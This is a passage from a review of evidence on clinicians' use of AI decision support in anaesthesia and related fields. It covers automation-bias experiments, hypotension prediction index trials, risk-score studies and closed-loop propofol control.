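Yang and colleagues present the assisted juniors as comparable in safety to the seniors. The differences between these groups were not statistically significant, but with 16 people in each group that does not prove equivalence. The confidence interval for accuracy runs from 4 points in the juniors' favour to 15 points in the seniors' favour, so the seniors could still be ahead by half of the 30-point gap that separated them from juniors working alone. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to set in advance the largest difference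 that would not matter and show that the whole interval fell within it. The seniors remained significantly better on airway cases.

The improvement over juniors working alone is more convincing, since it is large and comes from a randomised comparison. But those juniors could not consult a textbook, guideline or colleague, as they could in a hospital, so the study shows only that the chatbot is better than no help. Yang and colleagues conclude that such models are not yet suitable for emergencies during surgery and recommend them for planning and training.

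### How often doctors elsewhere follow wrong advice

The most dramatic results come from radiology. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

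These figures compare the radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done unaided. Part of the difference is probably because the right suggestions helped. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those from systems that hospitals use, and the radiologists knew that no patient would come to harm.

Intensive care doctors were much harder to mislead. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 of them in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed recommended doses, supposedly from an AI, which were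 safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for two. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to give the drugs automatically, compared with 29% of the safe ones.

The abstract gives a higher figure, 92% of unsafe recommendations rejected, because it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion. Asking for one would probably have prevented the error in a well-staffed unit. The nurse also used scripted arguments to try to change each doctor's decision in one case, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

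Several features of this experiment made the bad advice easy to reject. The doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the doctors had examined the patient and committed to a dose before they saw the recommendation. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, on new patients as they came in. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have led them to overestimate how often doctors would reject unsafe advice. Doctors would probably have accepted a moderately wrong dose more often.

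Even rejected advice can influence a prescription. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor moved from the original dose towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two doses, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. Suppose a doctor first chose 0.10 units of a drug and the AI recommended 0.50. If she moves a tenth of the way, she prescribes 0.14, 40% more than her original dose, while believing that she has rejected the advice.

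*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied an assistant that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the researchers randomly chose whether the doctor would see the assistant's suggestions. The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations, and these were its own errors rather than ones planted by the researchers. Doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 cases where they saw the suggestion (56.9%) and in 19 of the 47 where they did not (40.4%).

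The second group makes the study valuable because it suggests that many doctors would have made the same mistake without seeing the assistant's suggestion, so the 56.9% cannot all be attributed to the assistant. The difference between the groups, about 17 percentage points, is a better estimate of its effect. That difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), and the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 3 points to an increase of 37.

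The suggestions had about the same effect when they were right. If the assistant's main suggestion was correct in all the remaining consultations, doctors agreed with it in 82% of them when they could see it and 64% when they could not, a difference of 18 points. On these rough figures, the doctors' reliance was poorly calibrated, since correct suggestions should sway them more than wrong ones. They still did better overall with the assistant, listing the correct diagnosis among their first three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

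Evidence from real patients is scarce. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) describes a review of 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics that used an LLM. Reviewers judged the model's recommendations actively harmful in 115 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Some clinicians may have intended the same treatment anyway. In 118 other consultations, the reviewers found that an existing risk to the patient had been fully removed. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days.

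AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. An anaesthetist would make the same kind of error, called an omission error, by missing a blood vessel that ultrasound software had left uncoloured. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

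### Time pressure and inexperience

An anaesthetist often has less time than any of these doctors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from a working AI. Half the images had a ten-second limit. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

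Participants abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one equally often with and without a countdown, in 19 of 280 decisions each. These errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 points from the true percentage compared with 19 without the countdown. Participants also relied more on the AI's figure under time pressure, with average reliance rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it).

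The difference in the size of the errors is based on only 38 decisions, and the researchers did not test it statistically. They also did not ask participants to repeat the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between two attempts. Rosbach and colleagues note that studies in other fields disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. The pressure of a ten-second countdown for one image is also very different from that of sudden bleeding during an operation.

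Inexperience has a clearer effect, at least in reading images. Pathology participants with more years of practice relied less on the AI, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 scans both with and without AI.

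Experience seems to matter less when doctors choose a drug dose. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports a computer-based experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed two drugs. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced their doses, and this influence did not correlate with clinical experience. Festor and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often juniors and seniors stopped unsafe recommendations. But juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%, so a junior may be as safe as a senior when there is a senior nearby to ask, a protection that a junior working alone at night does not have.

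Experts may resist wrong advice better when reading images because they can see the answer for themselves, whereas even specialists disagree about the best dose of noradrenaline in sepsis. Anaesthetists both read images and choose drug doses. If the pattern holds for them, a consultant would be well protected against a wrongly coloured nerve on an ultrasound image, but less so against a plausible but wrong drug dose for a complicated patient.

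General training about AI does not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half received ordinary LLM advice, and the other half received advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

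### Whether explanations protect clinicians

Designers often propose that an AI should explain its advice so that clinicians can catch its mistakes, but the results so far are discouraging. Sebin and Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations, but these did not significantly protect them from following the wrong advice.

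The intensive care simulation offers a possible reason. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses had produced usable data. The screen showed four kinds of explanation beside each recommendation, such as the patient data that had influenced the AI most and its prediction of how the dose would affect the risk of death. The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the explanations.

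The doctors also did not look more at the patient's monitor or chart after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues infer that the doctors did not recheck the patient's data to see why the advice might be unsafe. They may not have needed to, because they had just examined the patient and the doses were extreme. A second look at the record would be the main way to discover a subtler error, like the missed heart valve.

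The study was too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations. It also used the same explanations for safe and unsafe advice, so reading them carefully would not have helped a doctor spot the unsafe advice. A real system's explanation might reveal the error, for example if it based a high dose on an obviously false blood pressure reading.

Doctors' opinions of explanations do not reliably predict the explanations' effect. The 19 doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but those who rated a type of explanation highly did not look at it more. In the experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, advice with a simple explanation influenced prescriptions no more than advice without one, and the doctors' opinions of the explanations again did not match their behaviour.

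An explanation can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite research in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, whether or not the explanation was good. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, so they may be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its result. Changing how clinicians receive advice, such as by asking for their own decision first, may help more than an explanation.

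### When the help outweighs the harm

An AI system can mislead clinicians and still improve their decisions overall. Let *h* be the clinician's accuracy alone and *a* the accuracy of the AI. Let *r* be the share of her wrong answers that she corrects when the advice is right, and *w* the share of her right answers that she abandons when the advice is wrong. If the two make their errors independently, her accuracy with the AI is:

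team accuracy = *h* + *a*(1 − *h*)*r* − (1 − *a*)*hw*

The middle term is the gain from corrected answers, and the last term is the loss from commission errors.

Suppose an anaesthetist is right in 70% of cases and the AI in 75%. She accepts 80% of the AI's valid corrections, but also gives up 40% of the right answers that the AI contradicts. In 1,000 cases, she would get 700 right alone. The AI is right in 225 of the 300 that she gets wrong, and she corrects 180 of them. It is wrong in 175 of the 700 that she gets right, and she gives up her answer in 70 of those. She finishes with 810 right answers, or 81%.

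With an AI that is right only 40% of the time, she would correct 96 wrong answers but change 168 right answers to wrong ones. Her accuracy would fall to about 0.63, lower than if she worked alone. In this example, she breaks even when the AI is about 54% accurate. An AI can therefore help her even if it is less accurate than she is, as long as she accepts good corrections more often than bad ones. If she followed right and wrong advice equally often (*r* = *w*), the AI would help only if it were more accurate than she was.

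An AI that improves a junior's accuracy can reduce an expert's. If a consultant who is right in 95% of cases responded to advice in the same way as the first anaesthetist, the AI that is right 75% of the time would lower her accuracy to 88.5%, because she has far more right answers to lose than errors to correct. To avoid losing accuracy, she could abandon no more than about 13% of the right answers that the AI contradicted.

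Cusacovich and colleagues found a similar pattern in general practice. The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest. However, they measured difficulty by how often doctors without the assistant had solved each case. This probably exaggerates the pattern, because a few unlucky answers in that group would make a case look hard and the assistant look helpful, while a few lucky ones would do the reverse.

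Their study also casts doubt on the assumption that the AI and the clinician make independent errors. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could not see its suggestion still gave the same wrong diagnosis 40% of the time, which suggests that the same features of a case misled both. An AI that tends to be wrong in the same cases as the clinician is less useful than its overall accuracy implies. In the first example, if the AI were still right in 750 of 1,000 cases but in only 150 of the 300 that the anaesthetist gets wrong, she would correct 120 wrong answers and change 40 right ones to wrong, for an accuracy of 0.78 instead of 0.81.

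Few experiments report the data needed to calculate *r* and *w*. Yang and colleagues had the juniors write a plan before they consulted the chatbot, which is the right design for this purpose, but published scores only for the final plans. In the pathology study, participants abandoned 38 right answers for wrong advice and corrected 29 wrong answers. The researchers report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%, but this is a share of all 560 decisions. To find *w*, they would have to divide the 38 by the number of cases in which the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. If there were 100 such cases, *w* would be 38%, and if there were 200, it would be 19%.

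Clinicians do not necessarily accept an AI's corrections, even when the AI is accurate. Sánchez cites a trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians with access to GPT-4 scored so much lower than GPT-4 alone.

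The formula also gives every answer equal weight. Most of the 180 answers that the anaesthetist corrects might be minor improvements to a plan, while one of the 70 that she changes from right to wrong could be a thousandfold overdose. To judge whether a tool makes patients safer, a hospital would need to weight each change by the harm it could cause or prevent.

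## Alerts and risk scores that clinicians do not act on

Clinicians ignore some warnings by mistake and others for good reason. Warnings of low blood pressure are the best-studied example in anaesthesia because researchers have tested them in randomised trials during real operations.

### From pressure wave to treatment

The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, usually reads the arterial pressure wave through a thin tube in an artery. It turns the wave into a number from 0 to 100, and the monitor sounds an alert when the number passes a set level, 85 by default. An alert at 85 does not mean that 85 of every 100 such patients will have low blood pressure, even though the number looks like a percentage.

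The alert also does not identify the cause, so the anaesthetist has to look for it, helped by a second screen of measurements. If the amount of blood the heart pumps varies a lot with each ventilator breath, the patient may need fluid. If the blood vessels have relaxed, a drug that narrows them (a vasopressor) is more suitable. If the heart is contracting weakly, the patient may need a different drug. The anaesthetist can also wait, for example when the surgeon is about to stop pressing on a large vein.

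In the largest trial of the index, the protocol recommended treatment when the index exceeded 80. The recommended treatments were 250 ml of fluid when measurements suggested that the patient needed volume, and 5 to 10 mg of ephedrine as the preferred vasopressor. The warning helps the patient only if the anaesthetist notices it, believes it, finds the cause and treats it within a few minutes.

### Why most alerts can be false

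Even an accurate program gives mostly false alerts if the event it predicts is rare. Suppose it assesses patients at 1,000 moments, and low blood pressure follows 50 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of these 50 moments that it flags, is 0.88. Its specificity, the share of the other 950 that it correctly does not flag, is 0.87. The index's developers reported these two values in 2018 for warnings 15 minutes ahead.

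The program would flag 44 of the 50 moments that precede low blood pressure, and about 124 of the 950 that do not. The anaesthetist would therefore receive 168 alerts, of which 44 are true, so the positive predictive value is 44/168, or about 26%. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × event rate) / [sensitivity × event rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate)]

The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the event is among the patients. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 63% if the event rate were 20%, but only 6% if the rate were 1%. A hospital that extends the tool from its sickest patients to everyone will therefore get a larger share of false alerts.

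By the threshold rule, a 26% chance of low blood pressure justifies a mild treatment with a threshold of 20%, but not a riskier drug with a threshold of 60%. An anaesthetist is right to ignore an alert altogether when she has checked that something else explains it, such as a kinked arterial line or a vasopressor she has just given that has not yet taken effect.

*Alert fatigue* is when clinicians respond less to warnings after seeing many that were false or needed no action. This is reasonable at first, since a clinician who sees about three false alerts for every true one should respond less urgently to the next. It becomes harmful when she stops checking which alerts deserve a response. If she ignores half of the 168 alerts at random, she will miss about 22 of the 44 true ones, but if the 84 she ignores are all false, she will miss none. Her response rate is 50% in both cases, so a low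 response rate alone is not evidence of alert fatigue.

To tell whether clinicians were right to ignore an alert, researchers need to know what happened to the patient afterwards. This does not work for alerts that clinicians acted on, because a true alert followed by successful treatment looks like a false alarm in the record.

An alert can also come too late. In a randomised trial of 1,598 patients, extra screen alerts and pager messages for a systolic pressure below 80 mmHg did not reduce low blood pressure or the length of hospital stay. These alerts came only after the pressure had fallen, which may be why they did not help. A predictive index is meant to let clinicians act earlier.

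### The dispute over the index's accuracy

The 26% in the example depends on the developers' figures being right. Enevoldsen and Vistisen argue in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (2022) that the way researchers selected their data made the index look better than it is. The developers compared moments before low blood pressure, defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, with moments from periods when the pressure stayed above 75. This left out patients whose pressure stayed between 65 and 75.

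If low blood pressure follows 20 of the 100 moments at which a patient's pressure is 72 mmHg, an anaesthetist who sees a reading of 72 should estimate the risk at 20%. If researchers remove the other 80 moments from the data, low blood pressure follows every remaining reading of 72, and the reading appears to be a perfect predictor. The index would look too accurate for the same reason, because the current pressure is one of its inputs.

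Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, add that this selection may have forced the algorithm to learn almost exclusively from mean arterial pressure. If so, the alert adds little to what the anaesthetist can already see on the monitor.

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), whose team included developers of the index, responded to this criticism in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. A backwards analysis starts with episodes of low blood pressure and looks at the earlier values of the index. A forwards analysis starts with each value of the index and follows what happens to the patient, which is closer to the anaesthetist's situation. The team concluded that the index was about as accurate by the forwards method as by the original one.

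This reply addresses how well the index predicts low blood pressure, but not whether it predicts better than the blood pressure alone. *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective* made that comparison in 100 patients having elective surgery. A plain blood pressure alarm set in the low 70s of mmHg performed about as well as the index, and only about a third of the alarms from either method came before low blood pressure. An anaesthetist who watches the pressure closely may therefore lose little by ignoring the index. A distracted anaesthetist might benefit from its alerts, but a much simpler alarm could provide the same benefit.

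*Methodological insights on building and evaluating models for early warning of hypotension* compares models with and without data from periods when the patient's blood pressure was already low at the time of prediction. Including these periods could make any such model look more accurate than it is, because it is easy to predict low blood pressure in someone who already has it.

### Trials of the index in the operating theatre

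A tool that predicts no better than a pressure reading could still help if it makes clinicians act sooner. Most trials have tested this by measuring the *time-weighted average* of low blood pressure, which combines how far the pressure fell below 65 mmHg with how long it stayed there. If the pressure is 60 mmHg for 20 minutes of a 200-minute operation, it is 5 mmHg below that threshold for a tenth of the time, so the average is 0.5 mmHg.

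| Trial | Patients | Low blood pressure, index v usual care | Kidney injury, index v usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijnberge and colleagues | 68 | 0.10 v 0.44 mmHg | Too few patients to judge |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | 214 | 0.14 v 0.14 mmHg | Too few patients to judge |
| *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* | 99 | 0.16 v 0.50 mmHg | Too few patients to judge |
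| Habicher and colleagues | 150 | Fewer and shorter episodes | 6.7% v 4.2% |
| Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues | 917 | Not measured | 6.1% v 7.0% (moderate or severe) |

In the first trial, at one hospital in Amsterdam, clinicians received both the index and a guide to finding and treating the cause (Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues, 2020, *Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*). The median time with low blood pressure was 8 minutes, compared with about 33 minutes under usual care. Mathias (2020), in *Effect of AI early warning system for intraoperative hypotension*, reports that episodes of high blood pressure did not increase. CTSNet's *A Machine Learning Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* reports two deaths in the usual-care group and none with the index, too few to support any conclusion about survival.

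This trial could not show how much of the improvement came from the index, because clinicians received the treatment guide at the same time. They also knew which patients had the index and may have watched those patients' blood pressure more closely.

Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues (2020) found no improvement in an American pilot trial, *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension*. Clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the alerts. The researchers suggest that the warnings may have come too late, the treatment algorithm may have been too complicated, or clinicians may have ignored the alerts. They planned to use a lower alert threshold and a simpler algorithm in future work.

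Among episodes in which clinicians intervened, there was less low blood pressure with the index. This does not show that more treatment would have made the trial a success. Clinicians may have acted on the alerts that gave them the most time or had an obvious cause, and these episodes could have been easier to treat.

Patients under usual care also had little low blood pressure to prevent. They averaged 0.14 mmHg, less than a third of the figure for usual care in Amsterdam, so even perfect use of the alerts could have made only a small difference. The ignored alerts are therefore only one of at least two plausible explanations for the lack of effect.

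*The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* reports a clear reduction in low blood pressure, but patients in the index group also had more high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a vasopressor. This is a likely result of acting on uncertain warnings, since treating a patient whose pressure was not about to fall may raise it too high.

Other evidence suggests that the index can have an effect even when clinicians do not follow every instruction. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* reports a pilot trial in major face, ear, nose and throat surgery. Adherence to the protocol was 70.6% in the group with the index, yet these patients had less hypotension than those who received usual care. A third group, treated under a protocol without the index, had adherence of 64.4% and did not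 differ significantly from usual care. Attributing the difference to the index would require a direct comparison between the two protocol groups.

On average, the trials favour the hypotension prediction index, but that average is not a reliable guide to what another hospital should expect. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* found that the index reduced the time patients spent with low blood pressure by about 16 minutes per operation. However, an estimated 90% of the variation between the trials' results was due to real differences between them rather than chance. Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*, also found a reduction in low blood pressure when they pooled trials in abdominal surgery. They considered the clinical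 relevance of this reduction uncertain because the trials were unblinded and had a high risk of bias.

### Better blood pressure without healthier patients

Patients benefit only if preventing low blood pressure also prevents harm. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), the largest trial in the table, tested this at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan by measuring moderate or severe kidney injury within seven days of surgery. The risk ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49). Complications occurred in 31.9% of patients with the index and 29.7% without it, and the median hospital stay was six days in both groups.

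One reason for this result may be that the model is weak. If the index adds little to the blood pressure reading, experienced staff would have recognised many of the same problems without it. Usual care was also good, since 45.9% of patients receiving it had a monitor that measured how much blood the heart was pumping.

Clinicians may also have failed to follow the advice. All the hospitals had previous experience with the index, but the trial lacked data on adherence to the protocol, and no researcher was in theatre to observe it. The drug records show that having the index changed treatment, so clinicians did not simply ignore it. With the index, 89.1% of patients received drugs to support their blood pressure or heart, compared with 76.9% under usual care, and the median dose of ephedrine was 30 mg instead of 18 mg. These totals do not show how clinicians responded to individual alerts.

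The remaining possibility is that clinicians followed the advice but patients did not benefit. Brief falls in blood pressure may not cause much kidney injury. The two often occur together, but sicker patients are more prone to both, so the association does not prove that treating the pressure will protect the kidneys. The trial did not measure low blood pressure during surgery, so it cannot show whether the extra drugs reduced it.

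The trial was also too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues planned the trial assuming that the index would halve kidney injury from 10% to 5%, but only 7% of patients under usual care developed it. With so few cases, the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of almost half to an increase of about half.

*Year in Review 2025* reports that, in the trial by Habicher and colleagues, clinicians who used the index during lung surgery reduced the number and total duration of episodes of low blood pressure. Kidney injury occurred in 5 of 75 patients with the index and 3 of 71 without it. This fits the idea that staff followed the advice without helping the kidneys, but eight cases are too few to settle the question.

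Prediction before surgery has not improved outcomes either. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) describes the PRETREAT trial, which used a model to estimate each patient's risk of low blood pressure. Clinicians in one group aimed to keep mean arterial pressure at or above 70, 80 or 90 mmHg, with higher targets for patients at higher risk. The investigators planned to include 5,000 patients but stopped early because a benefit had become very unlikely.

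Six months after surgery, average disability scores in PRETREAT were 17.7 with personalised targets and 18.2 with routine care (lower is better). None of the 23 secondary outcomes differed significantly. The trial tested the model and the higher targets together, so it is unclear whether the model misjudged the patients' risk, clinicians missed the targets, or the higher pressures did not help. The result is still discouraging for a hospital considering the whole package.

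### Risk predictions and remote advice

Low blood pressure alerts require an immediate response, but other tools estimate the risk of complications days or weeks later. In the Perioperative ORACLE trial, Fritz, King and colleagues (2024) tested whether such estimates improve clinicians' own predictions (*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications*). Working remotely, 89 anaesthesia clinicians reviewed 5,071 surgical cases and predicted death within 30 days and kidney injury within seven. In a randomly chosen group of cases, they also saw a model's predictions.

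The clinicians took the model's predictions into account. Their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for death when they saw its predictions and 0.62 when they did not, and 0.79 and 0.54 for kidney injury. But their own predictions were not significantly more accurate with the model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.793 for death with the model and 0.780 without it, and 0.734 and 0.688 for kidney injury. The difference for kidney injury (P = 0.06) leaves open the possibility of a modest improvement.

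ORACLE therefore rules out one common explanation for a null result, that clinicians ignored the model. The model probably added little to what they could learn from the patient's record. If a clinician already thinks that a frail patient having major surgery is at high risk, a high score from the model will make her more confident but no more accurate. The trial did not test whether better predictions would change treatment, because the clinicians who made the predictions were not treating the patients.

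The same American research group also tested a remote support service in the TECTONICS trial (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2024). Clinicians watched operations from a control room and sent recommendations to colleagues in theatre, based on case reviews, machine-learning forecasts and alerts from the monitors. The trial included 71,927 operations, far more than any trial of the blood pressure index.

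| Outcome in TECTONICS | Remote support | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Respiratory failure | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Kidney injury | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Delirium, among patients assessed for it | 32.7% | 32.1% |

None of these differences was significant, and the trial was large enough to make a substantial average benefit unlikely. It could still have missed a benefit for a small group. For example, if the theatre team followed a recommendation in only 5% of operations, and this reduced those patients' risk of death from 5% to 4%, the gain would be important for them. But overall mortality would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, too little to detect even in 72,000 operations.

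The outcomes alone cannot show at which stage the support failed. The forecasts may have been inaccurate, the anaesthetist in theatre may have rejected sound recommendations, or she may already have planned to take the recommended actions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to record what she planned before each message, how she responded to the message and whether the recommended action was right.

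TECTONICS also relied on human colleagues to decide which warnings to pass on, so it did not test an AI system on its own. Their filtering might have removed false alerts, but it added another step at which a useful one could be lost.

### A risk score that nobody owns

Staff at Singapore General Hospital describe a different reason for not acting on CARES-ML, the hospital's preoperative risk score. The score predicts death within 30 days of surgery and an intensive care stay of more than 24 hours. Thai (2026) reports interviews, conducted between February and August 2025, with 27 nurses and clinicians who had used it at the preoperative clinic.

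The staff thought the score was promising for ambiguous cases but added little in routine ones. They also found its output generic and had no clear instructions for acting on it. For example, a nurse who sees that a patient is at high risk of needing intensive care could book a bed, ask for a senior review or suggest postponing the operation. If the hospital has not specified which to do, she may record the score and carry on as before. Thai reports that staff had come to use the score because the process required it rather than to improve care.

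The staff also doubted the score because they could not see clearly what went into it and had little evidence at the time that it improved patients' outcomes. Both are reasonable grounds for caution. A clinician who doesn't know whether the score already accounts for a patient's heart failure cannot tell whether to add that risk, and may count it twice.

It was also unclear whose job it was to act on the score, and the professional hierarchy further weakened the staff's sense that it was theirs. A nurse may notice a high score but assume that the anaesthetist will deal with it, while the anaesthetist assumes that anyone concerned would have called. The patient may then get no extra care, even though both behaved reasonably. Greater trust in the model would not solve this problem, because neither knows that they are responsible for the next step.

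Fragmented screens, inconsistent training and the clinic's workflow constraints made the score harder to use. Thai's recommendations include clear directives and a named role responsible for acting on the output.

The interviews give reasons why staff might not act on CARES-ML, but they don't show how often that happened or whether any patient was harmed. They included only people at one hospital who had already used the tool, and those who avoided it may have had other objections. The findings are still more direct evidence about daily practice than a survey asking anaesthetists whether they would use a risk score in principle.

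### Why agreement with past decisions proves little

Developers sometimes avoid the difficulty of a trial by comparing an AI system's recommendations with what anaesthetists did in past cases. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management*. They ran ZW-AA-001, a Chinese system that recommends changes to anaesthetic and circulatory drugs, on the records of 1,008 patients from six hospitals. The paper lists the company behind the system among the authors' affiliations.

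The study counted a match when the system and the anaesthetist made the same kind of decision within a five-minute window. Overall agreement was 73.3%, but most decisions concerned propofol, the drug that kept the patients unconscious. Agreement on the other drugs was only 26.3%.

Even the figure for propofol overstates how often the system and the anaesthetists agreed. They agreed 91.1% of the time that the dose needed changing, but they agreed on whether to raise or lower it in only 3,746 of those 5,463 matches (68.6%). In the other 1,717, one would have given more propofol and the other less. The overall figure of 73.3% counts these cases as agreement, and it falls to about 53% if they count as disagreement.

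Too much propofol can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and too little can leave the patient aware during surgery. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician who follows such a recommendation blindly risks both.

The disagreements do not prove that the system was wrong, because no independent expert reviewed them. The system recommended ephedrine 481 times, while the anaesthetists gave 132 doses. It recommended urapidil, which lowers blood pressure, 1,509 times, while they gave 460. Chen and colleagues suggest that the system was more proactive and kept more strictly to its thresholds. The anaesthetists may have been too slow to treat, or they may have known that the pressure would soon recover.

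High agreement would not have proved a benefit either. A system that copied every past decision would score 100%, even on decisions that harmed patients, and would give the anaesthetist no new information. Chen and colleagues also point out that the agreement figures exclude the long periods when neither the system nor the anaesthetist identified a reason to act, which probably makes overall agreement look lower than it was.

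The records also cannot show what would have happened if the anaesthetist had followed the system's advice. Suppose the system recommended ephedrine at 10:05 but the anaesthetist gave none. All the later blood pressures come from a patient who did not receive the drug, and the system bases its next recommendation on them. Ephedrine might have prevented a long fall in blood pressure, or raised the pressure so far that the system would then have recommended urapidil to lower it.

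No anaesthetist in the study saw a recommendation, so the study provides no evidence on whether clinicians would notice the advice, reject a wrong change in propofol or tire of frequent suggestions to treat the blood pressure. The system recommended between 1.7 and 3.6 times as many doses of atropine, ephedrine and urapidil as the anaesthetists gave, so alert fatigue would be a real possibility in theatre. A prospective trial would have to measure clinicians' responses as well as patients' outcomes.

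## Supervising automated drug delivery and AI-guided nerve blocks

A closed-loop system keeps changing the dose until the anaesthetist stops it, whereas the patient's treatment stays the same if she ignores a warning of low blood pressure. Failing to notice a problem with a closed-loop system can therefore do as much harm as following bad advice.

### How a closed loop controls the dose

The closed loop described earlier starts with a number that a monitor calculates from electrodes on the patient's scalp. The most common is the bispectral index (BIS), which runs from 0 (no detectable brain activity) to 100 (fully awake). During surgery anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60. Software called the controller compares each reading with a target such as 50 and calculates a new dose of propofol. The infusion pump delivers that dose, and the next reading shows its effect.

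Many controllers use a fixed formula known as PID (proportional-integral-derivative). If *e* is the reading minus the target, then:

infusion rate = starting rate + *K*₁ × *e* + *K*₂ × (sum of past *e*) + *K*₃ × (rate of change of *e*)

The *K*₁ term responds to the current gap, the *K*₂ term grows for as long as a gap persists, and the *K*₃ term responds to how fast the gap is changing. Suppose the pump starts at 6 mg of propofol per kg per hour, and the reading rises to 60 and stays there. With invented but workable constants, the *K*₁ term adds 2 at once and the *K*₂ term adds 0.5 every minute. After eight minutes at that reading, the rate has doubled to 12. The increase helps a patient who needs more propofol than most people, but it is dangerous if the reading is false.

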